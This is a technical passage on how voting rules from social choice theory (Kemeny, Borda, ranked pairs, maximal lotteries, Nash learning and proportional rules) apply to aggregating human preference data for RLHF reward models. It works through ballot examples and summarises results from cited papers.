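When τ is close to zero, the loss on a comparison is almost 0 if the reward model scores the chosen response higher and almost 1 if it doesn't. With equal sampling, the total loss is then the number of comparisons the model gets wrong, which Kemeny's rule minimises. Under the ordinary logistic loss, a comparison that the model gets wrong by five points adds about 5, so a few badly fitted comparisons can outweigh many others. The new loss doesn't need a jury, because it works on separate comparisons from different people. However, its slope is nearly flat when the model scores the rejected response much higher,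 which can stall training. An and colleagues also tested it only on synthetic data.

They also propose a Copeland-like loss, and prove that for any single pair the best-fitting gap favours the majority's choice. With three or more responses, though, the loss doesn't implement Copeland's rule, because it still weights each pair by its margin. With a sharp curve and a small penalty on large gaps, it therefore also minimises disagreements. For a majority cycle, it would usually produce Kemeny's ranking, where Copeland's rule might give a tie.

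### One changed ballot

The 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues gave three different winners under three rules. They also show how differently the rules respond when people change their minds. Four people rank the responses ABC (A first, C last), four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10 and C to A by 15 to 8.

| Rule | Original result | One CAB voter switches to CBA | One BCA voter switches to CBA instead |
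|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | B and C tie, then A | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | B, C, A | Tie between BCA and CAB |

In the middle case, one person who still ranks C first now prefers B to A. Instant runoff still eliminates C first, but B now wins the final round by 12 to 11. Under Borda, B gains a point and ties with C at 25. The ranked pairs result stays the same, because that rule had already discarded the majority for A over B as the weakest in the cycle. There is no longer a cycle, since B now beats both A and C.

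Ranked pairs can also be sensitive to a single ballot. In the last column, one of the nine BCA voters moves C above B. The majority for B over C shrinks to 12 to 11, the same as the majority for A over B, so ranked pairs does not determine which of them to drop. Instant runoff and Borda keep their winners. Every rule has its own close cases, and a jury of this size will often produce them. If the population divides in the same proportions as the original ballots, a majority of a new random jury of 23 will prefer A to B only about 58% of the time.

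### Arrow's theorem

Since reasonable rules disagree, a developer might hope to find one that is best in every respect. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits that hope. With three or more responses, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the evaluators hold, the rule produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
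- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each evaluator orders A and B. Theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No evaluator is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

The 23 ballots show how independence fails. If C is removed from every ballot, A beats B by 12 to 11 under all three rules. When C is included, Borda and ranked pairs both put B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, so the rules can't follow all of them and must order at least one pair using information from the others.

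In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule allows a developer to train a model democratically, by which Mishra means treating every evaluator equally. Two companies could hire evaluators with the same preferences and still end up with different models because their voting rules differ. Mishra therefore wants developers either to agree on a common rule or to state their own in the model card, the document that describes a model at release.

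The recommendation is sensible, but Arrow's theorem isn't the reason for it. Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat evaluators equally, so by the theorem none of them can satisfy all the other conditions. The one they fail is independence of irrelevant alternatives. The 23 ballots are enough to show that reasonable rules can produce different results. Besides naming the rule, a useful disclosure would have to describe how responses were sampled and how many labels each pair received, since both affect the result. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the more modest point that fitting a reward model to several people's comparisons always violates one of the classical conditions, and that developers usually leave the choice of which one implicit.

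Mishra also draws on a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that giving two people each the final say over a private choice can conflict with what they both prefer. In Sen's classic case, as described by Stanford, a prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it than let a libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides about their own reading, the libertine reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. Mishra's version for RLHF, with two evaluators and three descriptions of a political party, doesn't contain this conflict, because one ranking respects both people's rights and everything they agree on. The theorem still matters where one model must give everyone the same answer. Where users can set the tone or style of their own assistant, a developer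 can keep those choices out of the vote.

### How far the theorem binds

Arrow's theorem applies to voting rules that must handle every possible set of rankings. If some sets never occur, its conclusion may not hold. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when majority cycles can't arise, an extension of majority rule satisfies independence, treats all voters and alternatives alike, and never overrides a unanimous preference.

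On the meat prompt, cycles can't arise if everyone sees the responses as lying on a line from A (it is wrong) through B (balanced) to C (it isn't), and likes a response less the further it is from their own position on either side. Ana's and Ben's rankings and Chloe's first ranking all fit this pattern, and B was their Condorcet winner. Chloe's later ranking (C, A, B) doesn't fit because it puts the middle response last, and it produced the cycle. Real responses also differ in tone, length and accuracy, so a single line is unlikely to describe them all. But a developer with jury data can check each prompt for cycles. If a prompt has no cycles and no tied pairs, ranked pairs, Copeland and Kemeny all return the same ranking for it.

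The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Ratings contain more information, and averaging them can keep A's position relative to B the same whatever happens to C. This works only if a 7 from Ana means the same as a 7 from Ben and people don't adjust their ratings to the other responses on the screen.

Conitzer and colleagues report that the general lesson for rankings is to weaken independence, since the alternatives are dictators, oligarchies or people with vetoes. Some rules weaken it less than others. Borda satisfies a version, described by Stanford, in which the result for A and B may also depend on how many other responses each person places between them. This helps little in RLHF, where that number depends on which responses the language model happened to generate.

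Removing the top or bottom response from Kemeny's ranking never changes the order of the rest. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) attributes this result to the voting theorist H. Peyton Young, who published it in 1988. On the original 23 ballots, Kemeny's rule ranks the responses B, C, A, and the remaining two keep their order if either B or A is removed. Removing C, the middle response, puts A above B. Borda ranks the responses C, B, A on the same ballots, and removing A, which came last, puts B above C. A developer who filters out obviously bad responses before or after the vote therefore has a reason to prefer Kemeny's rule.

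### When two groups agree

Reinforcement requires that two groups which each choose B still choose it when combined. In the notation of *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015), with P and Q for the two groups' ballots and F for the set of outcomes a rule selects:

if F(P) and F(Q) have any outcome in common, then F(P + Q) = F(P) ∩ F(Q)

The sets allow for ties. If one group ties A and B and the other chooses B alone, the combined group must choose B.

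Scoring rules, which award fixed points for each position in a ranking, have this property because points add up. Borda is one of them. Others are plurality, which gives a point for each first place, and veto, which takes one away for each last place. Young proved in 1975 that they are essentially the only ones. As Berker and colleagues summarise the result, a rule that selects winners and treats all responses alike satisfies reinforcement exactly when it is a scoring rule, given a technical condition that rules out jumps in the outcome when the proportions of voters barely change. (Treating all voters alike is also part of the setting.)

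Nine evaluators, split into two groups, are enough to show why majority rules can't have the property. The first group has six evaluators: two rank ABC, two rank BCA and two rank CAB. In the second group, two rank BAC and one ranks ABC.

| Group | A against B | A against C | B against C | Borda points for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Next three | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 | 4, 5, 0 |
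| All nine | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 | 10, 11, 6 |

The first group's rankings are symmetrical, so any rule that treats all people equally and all responses equally must produce a three-way tie. In the second group, B is the Condorcet winner and also wins under Borda. Reinforcement then requires B to win when the two groups are combined, as it does under Borda. But among all nine people, A beats both B and C by five votes to four, so a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner must choose A.

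Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that anyone who picks a deterministic voting rule must decide openly which of these properties matters more. Maximal lotteries, which choose at random, can have both. The case for B is that the first six people's ballots cancel out, favouring no response over any other, so it is odd that adding them should change the winner. The case for A is that five of the nine people prefer it to B, and someone has to explain to those five why B won. Neither argument seems decisive, but the case for A is probably easier to defend on a contested question put to the public, because outsiders can understand a majority vote without knowing how the ballots cancel.

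### Kemeny's compromise

Kemeny's rule satisfies Condorcet's principle and a version of reinforcement that applies to complete rankings instead of winners. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) prove that it is the only rule that does so while also treating alternatives equally and respecting unanimous preferences.

The nine evaluators' rankings show how it avoids the clash. In the first group, ABC, BCA and CAB tie for best because each contradicts 8 of the 18 pairwise preferences, while the other three rankings contradict 10. In the second group, BAC is best and contradicts only one preference. The two groups therefore have no best complete ranking in common, so reinforcement doesn't restrict the combined result. For all nine evaluators, ABC contradicts the fewest preferences, 10 compared with 11 for BAC, so A comes first.

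Kemeny also has a statistical justification. If there is a correct order, and every evaluator gets each pair right with the same probability of more than half, Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be correct. Young argues in *Optimal Group Decisions* that, under suitable conditions, looking for the correct order and seeking a fair compromise between people who want different things lead to the same method. This helps a developer who isn't sure whether disagreement on a prompt comes from mistakes or from values. Borda can be more accurate, though, for identifying only the best response.

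The usual objection to Kemeny is that it is hard to compute. Boehmer and colleagues add that even checking a proposed answer is hard, which makes the rule difficult to audit. When evaluators rank between four and nine responses, as InstructGPT's did, an ordinary computer can try every ranking, since nine responses have only 362,880. Twenty responses have about 2.4 quintillion, so long lists are difficult, although *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) shows that the difficulty disappears when preferences have enough structure, for instance when everyone's preferences fit along a single line.

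A more serious objection on contested questions is that Kemeny can ignore a minority completely. If 60% of evaluators rank ABC and 40% rank CBA, the result is ABC, as if the 40% had not taken part. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a variant that squares each person's number of disagreements before adding them up, so that large disagreements count more. On this split it selects BAC and ACB as joint winners, each one step from the majority's ranking towards the minority's. The variant still satisfies reinforcement but not Condorcet's principle, since A, which 60% put first, may no longer win outright.

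### Pooling separate rounds of feedback

A developer may collect judgements in rounds, with new evaluators each time, and train on everything gathered so far. Kemeny's form of reinforcement doesn't guarantee that a response which wins every round will win overall. For example, the first round might have 13 evaluators (four ABC, five BCA and four CAB) and the second six (four BAC and two ABC). Kemeny ranks B first in each round. When the rounds are combined, A beats both B and C by ten votes to nine, so Kemeny ranks A first. Ranked pairs gives the same winners. The developer could therefore announce after each round that B had won, then release a model trained to favour A.

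The ballots suggest a reason for this apparent mistake. Even in the first round, eight of the 13 evaluators preferred A to B. B won only because the majorities formed a cycle in which A's majority over B was the narrowest. With all 19 ballots there is no cycle, so A's majority over B counts. A developer who uses a majority rule should therefore treat the winner of each round as provisional and keep the data needed to recount. Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny require the number of evaluators who prefer each response in every pair, while instant runoff requires the full ballots.

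Under Borda, the points from the two rounds can simply be added, and B stays first in this example. The guarantee depends on both rounds comparing the same responses equally often, but the developer usually retrains the model between rounds, which changes the responses. Suppose the first round has mostly weak opponents, and B wins 9 of 10 comparisons while A wins 80 of 100. In the second round, against stronger opponents, B wins 30 of 100 and A wins 2 of 10. B has the higher win rate in both rounds (90% to 80%, then 30% to 20%). In the combined data, however, A wins 75% of its comparisons and B only 35%, because most of A's were against weak opponents. A Bradley-Terry fit partly corrects for this by accounting for the opponents' scores, but it doesn't offer the simple guarantee that comes from adding points.

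### Reinforcement is not repeatability

Reinforcement determines what must happen if two groups agree, but not how often they will. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a third of the voters rank ABC, a third ACB and a third BCA. Plurality and veto are both scoring rules, so both satisfy reinforcement. If the developer randomly divides a large group of these voters into two halves, plurality will almost always rank A first, B second and C third in both, because A has twice as many first places as B, and C has none. Veto depends on last places, which are spread evenly over the three responses. If one half has more than its share of people who rank A last, the other must have fewer, so the two halves typically produce opposite rankings under veto.

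Kemeny has reinforcement for complete rankings, but it isn't always very repeatable either. Berker and colleagues tested several rules on rankings of more than 1,600 proposals for time on the ALMA telescope in Chile, with ten reviewers for each proposal. Kemeny's results differed noticeably more between random halves of the reviewers than Borda's did, although the researchers limited its search to 15 minutes per split, so it may not have found the best ranking. On artificial data, the most repeatable rule depended on how the researchers generated the rankings. Kemeny did best under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the true order. Fitting the model directly worked best under Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

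Reinforcement ensures that a result on which all the batches agree doesn't depend on how the developer divided the judgements into batches. The result can still depend on which evaluators happened to be in the pool.

### Reasons for choosing

The choice of rule can depend partly on the evaluators' role. If they stand in for the developer or report on facts, and mostly differ through error, there is a clear rationale for Kemeny. If they represent the public, the developer has to say whether a majority should prevail or whether broad acceptability matters more. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer might also weight votes unequally, giving more weight to experienced evaluators or less to people who influenced one another. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply in the same way as in elections.

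The choice of rule also depends on which end of the ranking the developer cares about, because a reward model has to learn which responses to avoid as well as which to prefer. In simulations, Boehmer and colleagues found that rules that repeatedly eliminate the weakest candidate, such as instant runoff, were good at identifying the best candidates. Rules that repeatedly pick a winner, remove it and rerun the vote on the rest were better at keeping poor candidates away from the top.

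Evidence also supports settling the rule in advance. Berker and colleagues cite research in which people asked to choose between voting rules often favoured the one that helped their preferred candidate. Berker and colleagues suggest locking in a rule so that later repetitions must use it.

The table compares the main voting rules when they can produce any ranking. "Reworded copies" are near-identical responses that every evaluator ranks next to each other.

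| Rule | Always ranks a Condorcet winner first | Keeps a winner that two groups share | Keeps a full ranking that two groups share | Reworded copies can't change which other response wins | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | No | Broad acceptability matters more than majorities, and rounds should add up |
| Instant runoff | No | No | Yes | Yes | First choices matter most, and many responses are near-duplicates |
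| Copeland | Yes | No | No | No | Majorities should decide, whatever their size, by a count that anyone can follow |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | No | No | Yes | Majorities should decide, and many responses are near-duplicates |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | Yes | No | Majorities should decide, and evaluators differ mainly through random error |

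## Rules that randomise or keep several answers

All the rules compared so far produce one ranking. A language model already gives every possible response a probability, so an aggregation rule can set those probabilities directly instead of choosing a single winner.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery, in this sense, is a probability distribution over responses. To compare two lotteries, draw one response from each and count how many more evaluators prefer the first response to the second than the reverse. The average of this count over many draws is the expected majority margin. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. Write p for the lottery, q for a rival and M(x, y) for the number of evaluators who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Then p is maximal if, for every q,

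sum over all x and y of p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y) ≥ 0

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. At least one maximal lottery always exists, and exactly one exists when the number of evaluators is odd. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it with 100% probability.

The 23 ballots from the previous section contain a cycle: A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery is therefore 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. It ties with each response on its own:

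- Against A: 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0
- Against B: 3/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−3) = 0
- Against C: 3/11 × (−7) + 7/11 × 3 = 0

So it also ties with any mixture of them. C, which won under the Borda count, has the smallest probability.

### Stable proportions and stable answers

When one CAB voter switches to CBA, as in the previous section, B becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability of winning the lottery rises from 64% to 100%. If the population splits in the same proportions as the 23 ballots, B will be the Condorcet winner in more than a third of new random juries of 23.

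A much simpler rule is to pick an evaluator at random and use their favourite response. Theorists call this random dictatorship, although every evaluator has the same chance of being picked. On the 23 ballots, it chooses A with probability 8/23, B with 9/23 and C with 6/23. Changing one ballot can change a response's probability by at most 1/23, or about four percentage points. The switch from CAB to CBA leaves the probabilities unchanged because C is still that person's favourite. Nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking. The drawback is that only first choices count, so a compromise that everyone ranks second can never be chosen.

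Two runs with the same proportions can still produce different answers. If two runs had identical ballots and each drew one response with the random-voter rule, they would draw the same response only 34% of the time, or 49% of the time with the maximal lottery. The right test of repeatability therefore depends on when the draw takes place. If the model draws afresh for each user, the developer should compare proportions. With 1,000 randomly chosen evaluators, the random-voter proportions would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the population's. If the developer draws once and trains the model to give that response, the result depends on the luck of the draw as well as on who was in the pool.

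### Merging groups and rewording responses

Reinforcement and Condorcet's principle clashed in the earlier example with nine evaluators. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that this is the smallest number for which the conflict can arise with three responses. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict. The first six evaluators' preferences form a symmetrical cycle, so their lottery gives each response a one-in-three chance. The other three evaluators' lottery gives B with certainty. Because the two lotteries differ, reinforcement doesn't constrain the combined lottery, which gives A with certainty. However, a developer who published only one draw from each lottery would still have a one-in-three chance of announcing B for the first group, B for the second and A for all nine evaluators.

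Brandl and colleagues prove that two properties single out maximal lotteries:

- **Population-consistency:** if two groups both choose a lottery, the combined group chooses it too. This is a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, and the two are equivalent whenever the maximal lottery is unique.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding clones of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses, and the clones divide their joint probability as the rule would if they were the only options.

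The random-voter rule fails the second property. Suppose someone adds a reworded copy of B to the 23 ballots, and everyone ranks it next to B. B's nine supporters prefer the copy and the other 14 people prefer the original. The random-voter rule gives the copy a probability of 9/23 and the original zero, because only the nine supporters rank either version first. The maximal lottery gives the original all of B's 7/11, because the original would win a vote between the two versions.

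Under a few technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both properties, and no rule that avoids randomness has both. The original proof used proportions of voters. Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters, which makes it easier to compare with other results. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, which suits RLHF better than elections. It covers only exact clones, and the lottery can change when two responses are merely similar.

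### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can compute the lottery directly from complete ballots on three responses, but has to approximate it by training when the candidates are all possible texts and the data are incomplete. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats training as a game in which two players each choose a language model. Both models answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers their model's response. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching models. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any opponent.

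This is the definition of a maximal lottery with models in place of lotteries. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the two coincide when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the link and extends it to people who have no preference. The data still lead to the maximal lottery if these people pick at random when forced to choose and the order of the two responses is random.

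In practice the developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. It doesn't give each response a score, so it can represent a cycle. The developer then trains the language model through self-play, comparing its responses with those of earlier or current versions of itself.

Practical versions also reduce each player's payoff by τ times its KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose 70% of people prefer B to A, and the starting model gives each response half the time. At equilibrium, the odds in favour of B are e^(0.2/τ) to 1, where 0.2 is B's lead over an even split. The model gives B 88% of the time when τ is 0.1, and the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1 when τ is 0.02. Nash learning therefore magnifies a majority just as ordinary RLHF does. The two methods differ in which response benefits and in what happens when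 there is no majority winner.

*Jackpot!* tests both cases with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The only prompt asked for a favourite colour, and each dataset held 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. The researchers trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play method.

| Simulated population | Ordinary RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths rank blue, red, green; two-fifths rank red, green, blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
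| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| An even three-way cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first population has the same structure as the five evaluators who ranked A, B, C or B, C, A, and the results match the theory. The cycle is the most relevant case for repeatability because RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary, and another run might have settled on red or blue. The self-play model's even split, by contrast, reflects the population.

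The experiment checks the mathematics in a case with three one-word answers, and is weak evidence of how well self-play works on long responses. *Jackpot!* also presents the second row as evidence that the method is robust to irrelevant alternatives. The method is robust here because blue is a Condorcet winner with or without green. More generally, removing a response that has zero probability never changes a maximal lottery, but removing one with a small probability can. On the 23 ballots, C has a probability of only 1/11, but removing it raises A's probability from 27% to 100%.

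### How much average benefit a method can lose

Comparisons show which response people prefer but not how much they care, as in the Pell Grants example. *Distortion* measures how much benefit people can lose because this information is missing. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit of the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the benefit they could have had.

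Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's benefit u from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

chance of preferring x to y = σ(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

The number s (β in the paper) determines how reliably people pick the response that benefits them more. When s is about 4.6, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time.

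An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 18.7% of people get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response. The remaining 81.3% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. With s at 4.6, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority leans only slightly against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. A's average benefit is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081. But the data contain no sign that A is special, so with a long list of responses any method will probably miss it and lose a factor of about 2.3. In the most extreme version of this example, the loss approaches

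D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 2.34 when s is 4.6. No method can guarantee less than this for every population if each person makes only one comparison.

Nash learning achieves exactly this guarantee, and the proof is short:

1. By definition, the Nash model wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted model, including the one with the highest average benefit.
2. The curve σ lies between straight lines, so a win rate puts a limit on benefits. If x beats y at least half the time on average, then u(x)/4 is on average at least ℓ × u(y), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.
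3. The best model's average benefit is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash model's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D.

The corresponding argument for the Borda count has to use the straight lines twice, which gives D² instead of D.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the starting model | Distortion with such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D (2.34 when s is 4.6) | D |
| RLHF with a reward model, or DPO | More than D, at most D² (5.5 when s is 4.6) | Can grow exponentially with s |

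The last entry comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model can give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model then learns mainly how A and B do against C. If a tiny minority loves B, B can do slightly better against C than A does, even though A is better on average for the population. The limit on drift keeps the trained model from giving C, so it favours B over A. Nash learning avoids this by comparing A and B directly. For RLHF, the loss can be unbounded if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

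These results describe worst cases, so they favour Nash learning as a safeguard but don't show that typical RLHF models lose much. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do under a drift limit when the compared responses come from the starting model, a setup closer to ordinary practice.

A high average can also hide a group that does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups by letting the model's probabilities depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group would have received 28% more benefit from the single lottery that was best for it. Their method reduced that gap to 8%. The number of people needed grows only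 slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Serving people by group suits coffee better than moral questions, because on the meat prompt it might mean telling farmers one thing and students another.

### Giving each view its share

Nash learning can have the lowest possible distortion and still ignore the preferences of nearly half the population. If 51% of people prefer B to A, it always gives B, and if that share falls to 49%, it always gives A. To address this problem, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose population-proportional alignment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. It requires each response's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who like that response best.

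The random-voter rule meets this demand perfectly but requires people's favourites, which can't always be worked out from pairwise data. If half the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B. But the favourites are A and C in the first population, and B and C in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is each response. People whose favourite is A prefer it to every other response, so their share can't exceed A's lowest pairwise win rate. The rule makes each response's probability proportional to its limit. On the 23 ballots, the limits are 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C, which give probabilities of 8/29, 11/29 and 10/29. The table shows how the two ballot changes from the previous section affect the rules' results, with probabilities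 in the order A, B, C.

| Rule | Original ballots | One CAB voter switches to CBA | One BCA voter switches to CBA instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 27%, 64%, 9% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 11%, 78%, 11% |
| Random voter | 35%, 39%, 26% | 35%, 39%, 26% | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| Proportional rule of Kim and colleagues | 28%, 38%, 34% | 27%, 40%, 33% | 27%, 37%, 37% |

The proportional rule is nearly as steady as the random-voter rule, and it needs only pairwise percentages. It also limits manipulation. A group making up a share w of the evaluators can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, so a group of 20% can raise it to 60% at most. That is a weak limit, but under Nash learning or RLHF a group can sometimes raise it to 100%.

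Proportionality conflicts with majority rule because no rule can guarantee every favourite a share and also choose a Condorcet winner with certainty. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the rule from one aim to the other. They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often people preferred the chosen film to a random one.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Smallest share any film received, relative to its number of fans | Average gain from manipulation |
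|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 | 6.1 points |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 | 1.2 points |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0.49 | Under 0.1 points |

The last figure in that row comes from a setting slightly closer to majority rule than the settings used for the other two. Every film received at least about half the probability its fans would justify, but the typical recommendation was much less popular.

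The results were weaker with a language model of three billion parameters. On questions about favourite colours with ten possible answers, the proportional method's smallest relative share was 0.09, compared with zero for DPO, and its win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary instructions, where GPT-4.1 simulated the evaluators and classified the responses, the smallest share rose from 0.13 to 0.14 for level of expertise and from 0.38 to 0.50 for style, while win rates barely changed. Kim and colleagues describe these experiments as initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

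### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to keep disagreement is to train several reward models, each with its own coherent ranking. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer one matches the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer B to A, models with 70% of the total weight should score B higher. The error is the squared gap between the two shares, averaged across pairs. A single reward model must rank one response higher, so its error on this pair is at least 0.3², or 0.09.

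The set of models can be small, just as a poll can survey few people. If each model copied one randomly chosen person, 25 models would match the population's split on a pair of answers with a typical error of no more than ten percentage points, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time, training each on the remaining error. In their experiments, the resulting sets had a lower error than the best possible single reward model, and the models in each set differed from one another. The method needs data on how people split, but not evaluator identities or predefined groups.

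A calibrated set might include a model with views that almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme outliers while adding only limited error. In a perfectly calibrated set, models that disagree with people more than 11 times as often as the best single model would can hold at most 10% of the weight, so removing them leaves a typical error of at most ten percentage points. This gives little protection on divisive questions. If even the best model disagrees with people 10% of the time, no model can disagree 11 times as often, so none counts as an outlier.

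Two runs could return different sets of reward models that are both perfectly calibrated. In the two populations that split 50–50 on every pair, one run could return a set with rankings ABC and CBA, and another a set with BAC and CAB. If the developer then trained a language model on each reward model and picked one of the language models at random for each user, the first run would mostly produce A or C, and the second B or C. A test of repeatability should therefore compare the responses that users would see as well as the calibration error.

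### Should users get answers by lot?

Users may find random answers careless or unfair. Language models already generate their wording partly at random, but people who ask twice whether eating meat is wrong expect the same answer in different words.

The objection applies more to the random-voter rule, which almost always randomises, than to maximal lotteries, which randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner or there is a tie. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner. In simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, one existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50. A developer using maximal lotteries should therefore expect more randomness when comparing many responses than when comparing three.

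Randomising is hardest to defend when a question has a correct answer. If 10% of evaluators prefer a response with the wrong dose of a medicine, the random-voter rule gives that dose to one user in ten. Following a competent majority would be safer. Proportional rules are better suited to matters of taste, and to contested questions where the developer has already excluded unacceptable responses.

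Brandl and colleagues argue that lotteries are easier to accept when a group decides often, as coworkers do when choosing where to have lunch, because the results even out. This argument is weaker for a language model. The developer sees millions of draws, but a user may ask about eating meat only once, and gains nothing from someone else getting a different answer. A model could at least give the same user the same answer each time and disclose that others may get a different one. An outsider could check how often the model gives each answer, to within about three percentage points, by asking the question from 1,000 new accounts.

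The alternative to drawing one answer at random is to keep several. Halpern and colleagues suggest presenting responses from different models side by side, combining them into one statement, or letting users choose the model that suits them. Letting users choose respects their preferences but may only confirm what they already think. Showing answers side by side can also disadvantage some people. On the meat prompt, a list containing both A and C is close to response B, so people like the later Chloe, who ranked B last, would get the kind of answer they like least.

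## Fitting the reward model without losing the rule's properties

In proofs about voting rules, each response can usually have any score, whatever the others get. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters. This lets it score responses nobody has judged, but it also limits the rankings it can produce. Suppose a very simple model takes as its only input the stance of a response to the meat prompt, coded 0 for A (eating meat is wrong), 1 for B (balanced) and 2 for C (it isn't wrong), and multiplies it by a single weight. A positive weight gives the ranking C, B, A and a negative one gives A, B, C. No weight puts B first, even if every evaluator prefers it.

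Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate the same limit with three points on a line. They also show that, for a model that adds up d weighted features, the limit begins beyond d + 1 responses. Up to that number, the model can produce every ranking unless the responses happen to line up in some special way. Real models have hundreds or thousands of features, but they have to score far more responses than that.

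### When everyone agrees and the score does not

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies this limit in a linear model. Each response is a list of known features x₁ to x_d, and its score is

r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Training adjusts only the weights θ. Developers can build a reward model this way by freezing a language model's internal representation of the text and training a final layer on top, though they often train the representation as well. The paper assumes that each evaluator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, with their own weights.

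The main theorem shows that the best linear fit can rank one response above another that every evaluator prefers. This can happen for any convex loss that never falls as the model's error on a comparison grows, including the logistic loss. The same example violates a majority condition, because the majorities form a ranking that the model could produce but the fit produces a different one. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that every evaluator has ranked every response.

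A version with four responses shows how this happens. It uses the paper's positions for A, B and C, and adds a slightly reworded copy of C. The two features are how critical each response is of eating meat and how detailed it is. Three evaluators give criticism a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 4. The other two give criticism a weight of −1 and ignore detail.

| Response | Criticism | Detail | Score for the three | Score for the two | Fitted score |
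|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, reworded | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

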